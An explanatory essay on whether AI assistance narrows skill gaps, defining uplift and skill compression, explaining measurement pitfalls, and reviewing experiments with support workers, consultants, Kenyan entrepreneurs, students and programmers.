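# Does AI assistance narrow skill gaps equally for attackers and defenders?

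## How a narrowing of skill gaps is measured

Generative AI often helps less skilled workers more than experts. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2025) listed ten studies that compared the two groups. The gap between stronger and weaker workers narrowed in seven of them, including studies of copywriting, legal work and customer support. It widened in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. The question here is whether any narrowing is equal among people who attack computer systems, people who defend them and people who oversee AI itself.

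An attacker tries to break into a system or use a technology to cause harm, and a defender tries to prevent the attack or limit the damage. Penetration testers work on both sides, attacking systems with the owner's permission so that the owner can fix the weaknesses they find. The same worry about misuse applies to biology, with pathogens instead of computer networks. An overseer checks what an AI system produces or does, and corrects or stops it. Most employers would welcome a beginner who performs like a veteran, but a beginner who attacks like one is a new threat, and a beginner who approves AI output as readily as a veteran is useful only if the approvals are right.

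Office experiments alone cannot show whether AI narrows skill gaps equally for attackers and defenders. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the best-known experiments gave every worker the same task, so we can learn little from them about people whose jobs consist of different tasks. Attackers, defenders and overseers mostly do different tasks.

### Uplift and skill compression

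Uplift is how much access to AI improves people's performance, compared with similar people without access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research institute RAND used the word for any gain from AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute used it for bad actors' gains on harmful tasks. The paper also objects that the word presupposes a gain. Some people do worse with AI, and their uplift is negative.

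Skill compression is a narrowing of the performance gap between less and more skilled people when both use AI. As a share of the original gap:

skill compression = 1 − (expert score with AI − novice score with AI) / (expert score without AI − novice score without AI)

Suppose novices score 40 out of 100 without AI and 70 with it, while experts go from 80 to 85. The gap falls from 40 points to 15, so AI has closed 62.5% of it (1 − 15/40 = 0.625). A value of zero means the gap has not changed, a negative value means it has grown, and a value above 100% means the novices have overtaken the experts.

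Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, measured almost exactly this quantity. In late 2025 they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution in a reply to their boss. They randomly chose which participants could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The novices had finished less than half of a post-school degree or had never started one. They trailed the more educated group by 0.548 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores spread) without AI and by 0.139 with it, so the gap narrowed by 75%.

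The gap can widen even when novices gain more than experts in percentage terms. If novices go from 10 points to 15 and experts from 60 to 78, novices gain 50% and experts 30%, but the gap widens from 50 points to 63, so skill compression is −26%. Novices do catch up in relative terms, because the ratio of expert to novice scores falls from 6 to 5.2. This example would also count as a narrowing on the inequality measures Benzell and Myers mention, which scale the gap by total output. But the ratio is not much use if breaking into a network takes 50 points' worth of skill, because a novice on 15 is still far short.

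The compression figure also doesn't show the level of performance. If experts' scores fell from 80 to 40 with AI while novices' scores stayed at 40, compression would be 100% even though neither group had improved. Readers therefore need both groups' scores with and without AI.

"Novice" and "expert" mean only the lower and higher skill groups in a given study, so whether AI appears to narrow the gap depends on how the study sorts people. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that AI flattened differences between learners when the researchers sorted them by grades or prior knowledge, but created a new one when they sorted the same learners by skill at working with AI.

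### Four traps

A test can be too easy to measure how much experts gain from AI. If experts already score 95 out of 100, AI can add at most five points, so novices will seem to catch up even if experts would improve just as much on a harder test. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on training people to work with AI, 68% of participants received 20 out of 20 on one task, so their scores could not be used to detect differences in skill among them. An AI model graded more generously than human raters, giving an average mark of 17.3 compared with their 11.8.

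Regression to the mean can make a skill gap appear to narrow when nobody's skill has changed. Suppose a company groups its staff by last month's scores. Scores reflect both skill and luck, so the bottom group includes some able people who had a bad month, and the top group includes some ordinary people who had a good one. Next month, luck is spread more evenly between the groups, and their average scores move closer together with or without AI. If lasting differences in skill account for 60% of the variation in scores, a 40-point gap shrinks to about 24 points on average. Someone comparing scores before and after AI was introduced would wrongly attribute that 40% narrowing to AI. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the gap among people with AI to the gap among people without it over the same period. It also helps to group people by something luck barely affects, such as education,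 which Cruces and colleagues used.

Pass-or-fail scoring can miss a narrowing of the skill gap because it ignores partial progress. Many security experiments use capture-the-flag challenges, in which players attack a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string, the flag. As *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes, a nearly complete attack earns nothing if the final flag submission fails. In a hypothetical ten-step challenge, AI might move novices from step two to step eight and experts from step nine to step ten. The gap would shrink from seven steps to two, but only the experts would now capture the flag, so the gap in flags would grow from zero to its maximum. The flag count may well be the better measure of present danger, because a break-in that stops two steps short is a failure. The step count gives earlier warning, because a slightly better tool could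 enable the novices to finish.

Whether a narrowing shows up also depends on where the pass mark is set. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a British university course in which a tutor checked AI-made study materials before students received them. The share of exam marks below the 60% grade boundary fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the expected trend. They found significant effects at every cut-off from 23 to 31 marks out of 50 and at none above, so an evaluator who looked only at the share of top grades would have found no significant effect.

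Self-selection is the hardest of these problems to correct afterwards, because people who choose to use AI differ from those who do not. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examined players who could request AI feedback on their games. Motivated players asked for more feedback and improved more, but the analysis indicates they would have improved as much without it.

Selection can cause a study to underestimate uplift as well as overestimate it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a trial in August 2025 in which experienced developers submitted their own tasks and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR judged its estimate of the effect unreliable. If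 experts hold back more such tasks than novices do, the measured narrowing of the skill gap is also wrong.

### Trials, rollouts and matched pairs

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI, so the people with and without it should be about equal in motivation and talent. Detecting skill compression takes a bigger trial than detecting uplift, because compression depends on the difference between novices' uplift and experts' uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study that is large enough to find a moderate average effect but has only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" between the two groups therefore shows very little about whether AI narrows the skill gap.

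Companies often cannot run a trial, but they do release tools in stages, and the people still waiting can serve as the comparison group. A well-known study of customer-support agents used this approach. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies, one of whom called these staggered rollouts an underused opportunity. The comparison works if the order of release depends on something like server capacity, but fails if managers give the tool to their best people first.

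Matched pairs help when a study has few participants. For *Beyond Automation* (2026), researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly chose which tester in each pair could use AI. Without the pairing, a few unusually strong testers could easily have ended up in the same group.

Even a clean trial usually measures the effect of having access to AI, not the effect of using it. In the Argentine experiment, 84% of the people given the assistant used it, and the researchers estimate that 13% of the people without it used some other AI against the rules. Both reduce the measured uplift. Paskov and colleagues also heard repeatedly that security and biology studies can't recruit real attackers. They use students and professionals instead, whose motives and constraints are different.

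### Three ways a gap can close

The same compression figure can come from quite different processes, and the difference matters once the tool improves or is no longer there.

AI can pass on expert practice. The assistant in the customer-support study was trained on successful agents' conversations and suggested their methods to everyone. Beginners gain a lot from this, while veterans gain little because they already work that way. Passing on expertise this way requires a good record of what experts do, which is easier to get in a call centre than among criminal hackers.

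AI can also supply an input that a novice lacks and leave the rest of the job to the novice. Cruces and colleagues explain their result by saying that the assistant helped people formulate and write an answer, which the less educated participants found harder, but participants still had to evaluate and combine what it gave them. On follow-up questions answered without the assistant, less educated participants who had used it earlier scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but they were again 0.200 standard deviations behind the more educated users. The higher score is evidence against pure copying, although some copying is hidden in the averages. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even when they put in little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked at the task.

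Finally, AI can do the whole task, at which point the user's skill ceases to matter. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe this with a formula from the theory of testing. Let F be the chance that a person can do the human part of a task, and c the chance that simply sending in the AI's own answer succeeds. They call c the AI floor. If everyone who cannot do the human part sends in the AI's answer, then

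chance of success with AI = c + (1 − c) × F

Suppose F equals the person's success rate without AI, 80% for experts and 40% for novices. With an AI floor of 90%, experts succeed 98% of the time and novices 94%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 4, a compression of 90%, which equals the AI floor. The novices have learned nothing, and the test now barely measures human skill. This hardly matters for an attack, because the attacker's ignorance doesn't reduce the harm to the victim, but it matters a great deal for oversight, because an overseer who passes on the AI's own verdict adds no check.

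*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments, warns that novices' gains on simple tasks may reflect "passive pasting", or submitting AI output without changes. This may apply to much of the early evidence, since more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The review found mixed evidence about who gains more on complex tasks.

### The jagged frontier, chatbots and agents

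AI does some tasks well and fails at others that look no harder. Researchers call this uneven boundary the jagged frontier, a term from an experiment with management consultants. When a task is beyond the frontier, the user has to notice that the AI's answer is bad. Dang and Nguyen call the expertise this takes the "judgement burden". They argue that skill gaps narrow where someone else supplies that expertise and widen where users must supply it themselves, because weaker users have less of it. This fits the studies they cite, but their own course does not test it, since no group of students received unchecked AI materials.

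The frontier of AI capability also moves, and the effect on the skill gap can change direction as it does. In Benzell and Myers's model, a job consists of several tasks, and workers hand a task to AI only if it is better at the task than they are. Suppose a job has two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the two skill levels. The novice has skills of 1 and 4, the expert has skills of 4 and 9, and AI can do only the first task.

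| AI's level on the first task | Novice output | Expert output | Gap | Skill compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0% |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | −25% |

At first, the AI is better than the novice but not the expert at one of two tasks, so only the novice uses it, and the gap between them halves. Once the AI outperforms the expert at that task too, both use it, and the expert's lead on the other task matters more and more. If the AI were better than both people at both tasks, the gap would disappear. The model assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are, which the paper acknowledges is not always true.

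How much of a job AI takes over depends on whether it is a chatbot or an agent. A chatbot answers questions while the person does the work, as in the Argentine experiment. An agent uses tools to plan and carry out many steps with little human input. Many programmers began using agents during 2025, and METR found that this disrupted its measurements of how long tasks took, because developers did unrelated work while an agent ran.

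Experiments struggle to keep up with such changes. METR (2026) reports that companies released four new frontier models during one biology trial. A result from a 2023 chatbot is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 agent. It could understate how much the agent narrows the skill gap if the agent can complete every step that used to stop a novice, or overstate it if the agent completes all but one and only an expert can do the remaining step.

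## Customer support and office tasks: where weaker workers gain most

Some of the best evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from a software company's support chats in 2020 and 2021. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) analysed three million chats by 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. An AI assistant, used by 1,636 of these workers, raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average and by about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced, but hardly changed the output of the best. The tool was several generations out of date by the time the final version of the paper came out in 2025.

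### The assistant and its rollout

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant's developer trained the model further on past customer chats, giving extra weight to those by top performers. The chats were labelled by whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions. On topics with too little training data, the assistant offered nothing.

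Two trainers had to introduce everyone to the tool, so members of the same team got it at different times. About 5% of the average team had it in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare changes in output between workers who had the tool and those still waiting for it. After accounting for workers' growing experience, they estimate that the tool increased the number of problems resolved per hour by 0.30, from a starting average of 1.97.

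The main weakness of this design is that managers decided who got the tool and when. The workers they chose were already resolving more problems (2.0 an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it). Comparing workers with their own past performance removes a constant lead, but it would not help if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway. Estimates from other statistical methods range from 0.22 to 0.58 extra problems an hour, or roughly 11% to 29%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The company ran a small randomised pilot first, but the researchers had no records identifying its control group, so they compared the 22 pilot users with everyone else who did not yet have the tool. They found a gain of about 10%.

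### Who gained and who lost

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months, then divided them into fifths. The lowest fifth gained 0.53 resolved problems an hour, or 36%. The next three fifths gained 0.32, 0.30 and 0.26, and the top fifth gained 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the narrowing was therefore between the lowest fifth and the second, and between the fourth and the top, while the gap between the second and fourth fifths narrowed by only 0.06.

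The gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank by about 0.51 problems an hour. The paper reports how much each fifth changed but not where it started, so we cannot calculate skill compression exactly. It would be 51% if the top fifth started one problem an hour ahead, and 34% if it started 1.5 ahead.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain much of this. The output of the top third kept rising after the tool arrived, and the pattern is much the same when workers are grouped by time in the job. With the tool, people in their first month resolved 0.71 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience resolved 0.03 more. New recruits who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

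The best workers handled slightly more chats per hour with the assistant, but their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell by small, statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's replies may have distracted these workers, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the study cannot show whether these workers relied on the AI too much or failed to adapt its output to their own expertise. The best workers followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, as weaker workers did. This could eventually make the assistant worse, because the developer kept training it on top performers' chats, although the researchers saw no decline during the study.

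### Did the tool spread expert practice?

Weaker workers began to write somewhat more like the best workers, as we would expect if the assistant passed on what the best workers knew. The similarity in meaning between low- and high-skilled workers' messages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55 without AI and 0.61 with it. The change is larger than it looks, since a top performer's own messages from before and after the rollout scored only 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about could also change the text.

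Outages offer a better test of whether workers learned from the AI system. When it occasionally failed for minutes or hours, people who were used to it had to work without it, but their chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before they first got it. The improvement was small in outages one month after they got it and larger after three months, consistent with gradual learning. It appeared only among people who had followed the system's suggestions closely from the start.

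This is evidence, though not very precise, that workers learned something. Outages were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter when the AI was working but even shorter during outages, which taken literally means that people were faster without it. The difference is more likely to be noise, or to reflect different problems coming up during outages.

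The assistant also helped most where workers lacked practice. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, by 14% for moderately rare ones, and by 11% for the rarest, where it had less training data. Among topics equally common overall, it saved each worker more time on those they had seldom handled.

Some of the gain may come from better English rather than better problem-solving. The assistant also made workers' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines, so a worker who already knew the answer but struggled to phrase it would improve without learning anything about software from the experts.

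All these results come from one company with a fairly stable product, where staff worked by text chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on old conversations could teach outdated practices where products change quickly.

### Alibaba's randomised trial

A larger trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, assigned AI access at random. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 workers who handled complaints on its shopping site Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 of them had an assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The chats lasted about eight minutes on average, compared with 40 at the software company, and most were about refunds.

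Workers with access to the AI identified the problem 7.9% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues attribute this to company rules, because the AI did not change what workers were allowed to offer, such as refunds.

These small averages hide large differences between workers. Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their customer ratings from the four weeks before the trial. The figures below are for workers who received the assistant.

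| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used AI | Average rating before | Average rating during trial | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25.3% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Third | 21.9% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Highest | 18.3% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

The gap between the top and bottom fifths fell from 1.82 points to 0.87, a narrowing of 53%. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of this, because Ni and colleagues compared the same people before and after, and sorted them by the same ratings they then used to measure the effect. Their regressions adjust for daily changes common to all workers, but that would not remove the problem. They report that the results hold when they sort workers by other measures, such as speed, so regression to the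 mean is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing. Still, 53% is best read as a high estimate.

The same doubt applies to the losses among the top fifth of workers. They used AI in fewer than one chat in five, so if their other chats were unaffected, ratings in the chats with AI would have to fall by about 1.5 points to lower their average by 0.28. That is a large drop to attribute to two lines of suggested text.

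There are other signs that AI hurt the top performers, though. Access to AI raised the share of their customers who came back with the same problem within three days by 0.9 percentage points, but did not raise it for any other group. A possible reason appears in the chat logs. Workers typically handled two or three chats at once, and top performers using AI spent longer in other chats before returning to a waiting customer. Their replies slowed in the later stages of a chat, after the assistant had done its part. Ni and colleagues found little support for other explanations. The top performers did not face a different mix of problems, get less accurate suggestions or handle more chats at once than similar workers without AI.

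Weaker workers also benefited more because they used the tool more. The researchers estimate that the lowest fifth would have gained about 0.39 points instead of 0.81 if they had used AI as rarely as the highest fifth did. The average worker in this trial had been in the job for only four months, so the top fifth were talented beginners rather than experts, and veterans might have reacted differently.

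### Office writing and problem-solving

Employers had already selected everyone in these two studies for the same job, which limits how far apart their skills could be. Experiments outside firms can compare a wider range of people. In an early experiment, Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of 453 professionals for short writing tasks (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They found that it cut the time the tasks took by 40% and improved the quality of the writing, with weaker writers gaining most.

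In a 2025 experiment in Argentina, Cruces and colleagues compared adults with different levels of education, and GPT-4.1 closed 75% of the gap in their scores. Scores rose by 1.242 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.834 among the more educated. Less educated people with AI scored well above more educated people without it.

Better prose explains only part of the narrowing. Without AI, 49.5% of the less educated group and 64.7% of the more educated group found the root cause of the business problem. With AI, the figures were 84.1% and 88.1%, so this gap narrowed by 74%, nearly as much as the gap in writing scores (76%). The test was hard enough to show differences at the top, since only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated AI group scored close to full marks. An AI model graded the answers. Two students also graded a tenth of them by hand, without knowing who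 had used AI, and largely agreed with the model.

It is less clear how much of this was the participants' own work. Of those who used the assistant, 64% pasted its full text into their answer, and less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated participants gave it more detailed instructions and more often combined its text with their own. Cruces and colleagues think this helps explain why some of the gap remained.

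Everyone answered the follow-up questions without AI, so the answers indicate how much of the narrowing depended on having the tool. The education gap was 0.300 standard deviations among people who had never had the assistant and 0.200 among those who had just used it. The second gap is 33% smaller, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.398). People answered these questions minutes after the task and about the same business problem, so the result cannot show whether they would do better on a new problem a month later.

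### What these tasks have in common

In all of these tasks, the AI's output was usually good enough to use. The support assistants were trained on many chats about the same kinds of problem. In Argentina, the researchers gave the assistant a report containing everything needed for the answer. A novice with poor judgement could therefore do well by accepting most of what the AI offered.

The tasks were also short. The Argentine participants took about ten minutes, and even the longer support chats ended within an hour. Nobody had to manage a plan over several days or build on an early AI mistake they had missed.

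Support workers also got quick feedback, because customers would soon tell them if a suggestion did not work. This may be why those who tried the suggestions kept some of the benefit during outages. The Argentine participants had no customer to correct them, although they could question the assistant before submitting their answer.

Even in routine customer work, the skill gap can widen if AI takes over the easy part. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a sales experiment with 40 workers and 3,144 customers, in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers before a human took over. Less skilled sellers took longer over each customer because the remaining customers were harder to deal with, while highly skilled sellers worked as fast as before or faster.

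## Consultants, entrepreneurs and programmers: where experts keep or extend their lead

In the support chats and the Argentine business task, people could usually accept what the AI gave them. Consultants, business owners and programmers more often have to decide which answers to trust, and some have done worse with AI than without it.

### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which hires about 1% of applicants. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on writing prompts.

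About half of the consultants, 385 people, planned the launch of a new shoe. The task had 18 parts, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple requests of this kind. Human graders gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to consultants without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4 and 5.9 to those who also had training. Consultants with AI also finished about 12% more of the parts and worked about 25% faster.

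The researchers split the consultants into a lower and an upper half by their scores on the first task. In the 2023 working paper, AI raised the quality of the lower half's work by 43% and the upper half's by 17%. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the gap between the halves fell from 22% to 4%. People still usually quote the working paper's figures, but Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives smaller gains for the journal version, 31% and 11%.

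Both sets of figures probably overstate how much AI narrowed the gap. They compare consultants' scores with AI to the same first-task scores used to sort them into lower and upper halves, so regression to the mean could account for some of the narrowing. The effect could be large, because among all 385 consultants, someone who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second. AI may have weakened that link, since two-thirds of the consultants were using it, but much of the gap might have disappeared without it.

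The overall spread of scores did not clearly shrink either. The standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. If AI had mainly helped weaker consultants catch up with stronger ones, we would expect a smaller spread. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 improved consultants' work on these tasks, but weak evidence that it narrowed the skill gap.

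The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how the data should be read. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews.

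| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Clarity and persuasiveness (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

If GPT-4 always picked the wrong brand, and consultants who ignored it did as well as those without AI, then it would have misled about 16% of the consultants who had GPT-4 alone and 29% of those who were also trained in prompting. The training may have made people more willing to rely on GPT-4's answer, although the difference is only marginally significant.

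The mistake was hard to notice because GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly and wrote a plausible argument, and the task looked no harder than the consultants' other tasks. They could have solved it by themselves, as most of the people without AI did. In an article from MIT Sloan, Dell'Acqua says people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends", which is consistent with the shorter working times.

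AI also made wrong recommendations more convincing. Graders who did not know which brand was right scored the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness. Without AI, wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 and right ones 6.0. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, which put them above right recommendations written without AI.

This part of the experiment does not show that AI widened the skill gap. Consultants who had got a similar case right at the start were 11 percentage points more likely to get this one right, and those in their first year at the firm were 12 points less likely. But these averages mix people with and without AI, so they don't show whether AI misled weaker consultants more often. This part also used only one task, chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. The result shows that AI can mislead skilled people in their own field, but not how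 often, and a newer model might well solve the case.

### Entrepreneurs in Kenya

An experiment in Kenya does show a widening gap. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners, starting in May 2023. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafes. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Half the owners, chosen at random, could use WhatsApp to consult a business adviser built on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others received a business guide, which almost nobody used.

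The researchers measured performance by combining owners' reports of their weekly and monthly revenue and profit over the next two months. On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect. But it raised performance by about 15% among owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median before the experiment, and lowered it by about 8% among those below the median. If these figures are taken at face value, the ratio of high to low performers' results grew by 25% (1.15 / 0.92 = 1.25).

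The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports the loss as nearly 10% and states more cautiously that high performers "may have benefited" by over 15%. Regression to the mean cannot explain the pattern, because the researchers compared each half with similar owners who did not have the adviser. They also planned the comparison between high and low performers in advance.

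The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Low performers were especially likely to follow generic ones, such as cutting prices or buying advertising. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that these moves often reduced profit margins without bringing in enough new customers to compensate. High performers more often found changes that suited their own business. One started selling a car wash detergent that customers wanted, and others found alternative power sources during blackouts.

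*Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026), citing a 2023 version of the study, gives a different reason for the gap, which is that low performers took harder and more open-ended problems to the AI. Later evidence points instead to how low performers used the answers. Otis and colleagues reported in 2024 that the groups did not differ in the number or kinds of questions they asked, and the journal version also attributes the gap to the choice of advice.

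This explanation is less certain than the gap itself. It rests on an exploratory analysis of chat messages and owners' descriptions of what they changed, not on a direct measure of the owners' judgement. Successful owners may also have had more money or customers, which let them carry out better ideas that poorer owners recognised but could not afford.

### Students who know how to use AI

If judging AI output is what matters, people who do it well should gain the most, even when they know little about the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. The students studied how large language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any resources except language models.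 All the students then took a multiple-choice exam without AI.

Students who had used ChatGPT scored 56% on average and the others 48%. The benefit did not detectably depend on grades or prior knowledge, but it was larger for students who were better at writing precise requests, checking the answers and refining them, a skill Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Students who knew little about the subject but were good at using AI benefited most, while those who knew little and were not good at using AI benefited much less.

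The result is suggestive, but the study has several weaknesses. The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers measured the crucial skill. It lists the skill among students' self-ratings from before the study, but later says the researchers inferred it from students' behaviour and never asked them to rate it. If it was a self-rating, it may partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm for AI.

Twenty students left the group without ChatGPT before the exam, compared with nine in the ChatGPT group, so the students who remained in each group may also have differed in motivation. The study found no difference by grades or prior knowledge, but with 179 students, this is weak evidence that there was none.

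The exam also measured what students had learned, whereas the consultants and entrepreneurs could use AI while they worked. Someone who is bad at questioning a chatbot might learn little from it but still use it to produce good work.

### Programmers

Results differ on which programmers gain most from AI. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. Cruces and colleagues report that developers with an AI coding assistant in these experiments completed 26% more tasks on average, and that the less experienced gained more.

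METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, is famous for finding a productivity loss. According to the paper's description, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

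METR's developers took about a fifth longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, though the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had greatly overestimated how much AI would speed them up, so even experts' impressions of their own uplift are a poor substitute for measuring it.

The two results are compatible. If AI speeds up novices and slows down experts, the gap between them narrows faster than if it helps both. The METR trial had no novices, so it cannot measure whether AI narrows that gap. It shows only that early-2025 AI tools did not help a small group of developers who already knew their code very well.

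METR's follow-up, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, points towards a speedup but does not rule out a slowdown. According to Dubach's summary, it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR judged these estimates unreliable. Developers held back tasks, and more developers than before refused to take part at all rather than work without AI. METR thinks this probably made the speedup look smaller than it was. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, though the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more.

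Other studies have found larger gains for experienced programmers. Imas describes a 2024 trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues in which more experienced developers benefited more, probably because it takes experience to check AI-written code and fit it into a larger program. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Daniotti and colleagues examined more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among the experienced, with little sign of any among those early in their careers.

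A study by Chen and Stratton, also from 2026, found no clear difference between senior and junior engineers. It covered about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that bought licences for Cursor or GitHub Copilot, another AI coding tool. Chen and Stratton compared firms that bought licences at different times and estimated that the tools helped engineers finish tasks 8.7% faster with no measurable loss of quality. The gains looked slightly larger for senior engineers, but Imas notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

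None of these studies shows who gains most from coding agents. Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of licences, so their result doesn't separate agents from code suggestions. METR's follow-up included agents but studied only experienced developers. A useful trial would give agents to junior and senior programmers and follow the code long enough to see who had to repair it.

Unequal use of AI can also widen a skill gap that a controlled experiment would find narrowing. In Chen and Stratton's study, only about half of the engineers had started using the tools 18 months after their firm bought them. Imas also cites a survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. In a study of 18,000 Danish workers that he cites, those who took up ChatGPT had already been earning more, but workers were slightly less likely to use it with each extra year of experience. At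 Alibaba, the weaker support workers used AI more, but their employer had built it into the chat window.

### Does judgement explain the widening?

One explanation for these mixed results is that gaps narrow when people can use the AI's answer as given, and widen when they must choose the problem or judge the answer. This explanation extends Dang and Nguyen's idea of a judgement burden, which grows as the AI's output varies more in quality.

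Poor judgement alone does not necessarily widen a gap, though. Suppose people accept every right answer from the AI, notice only some of the wrong ones, and do the task themselves when they notice an error. Novices can do 40% of the tasks alone and notice 25% of the AI's errors, while experts can do 80% alone and notice 75%. In Peh and colleagues' formula, F is then the chance of noticing an error multiplied by the chance of doing the task unaided, which is 10% for novices and 60% for experts.

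| How often the AI is right | Novices succeed | Experts succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| 90% | 91% | 96% | 5 points |
| 50% | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| 10% | 19% | 64% | 45 points |

The experts in this example are three times as good as novices at spotting errors, yet AI narrows the gap unless it is wrong more than 80% of the time. When the AI is right half the time, novices gain 15 points and experts gain nothing. Novices would otherwise have failed at most tasks, so even a mediocre AI can help them.

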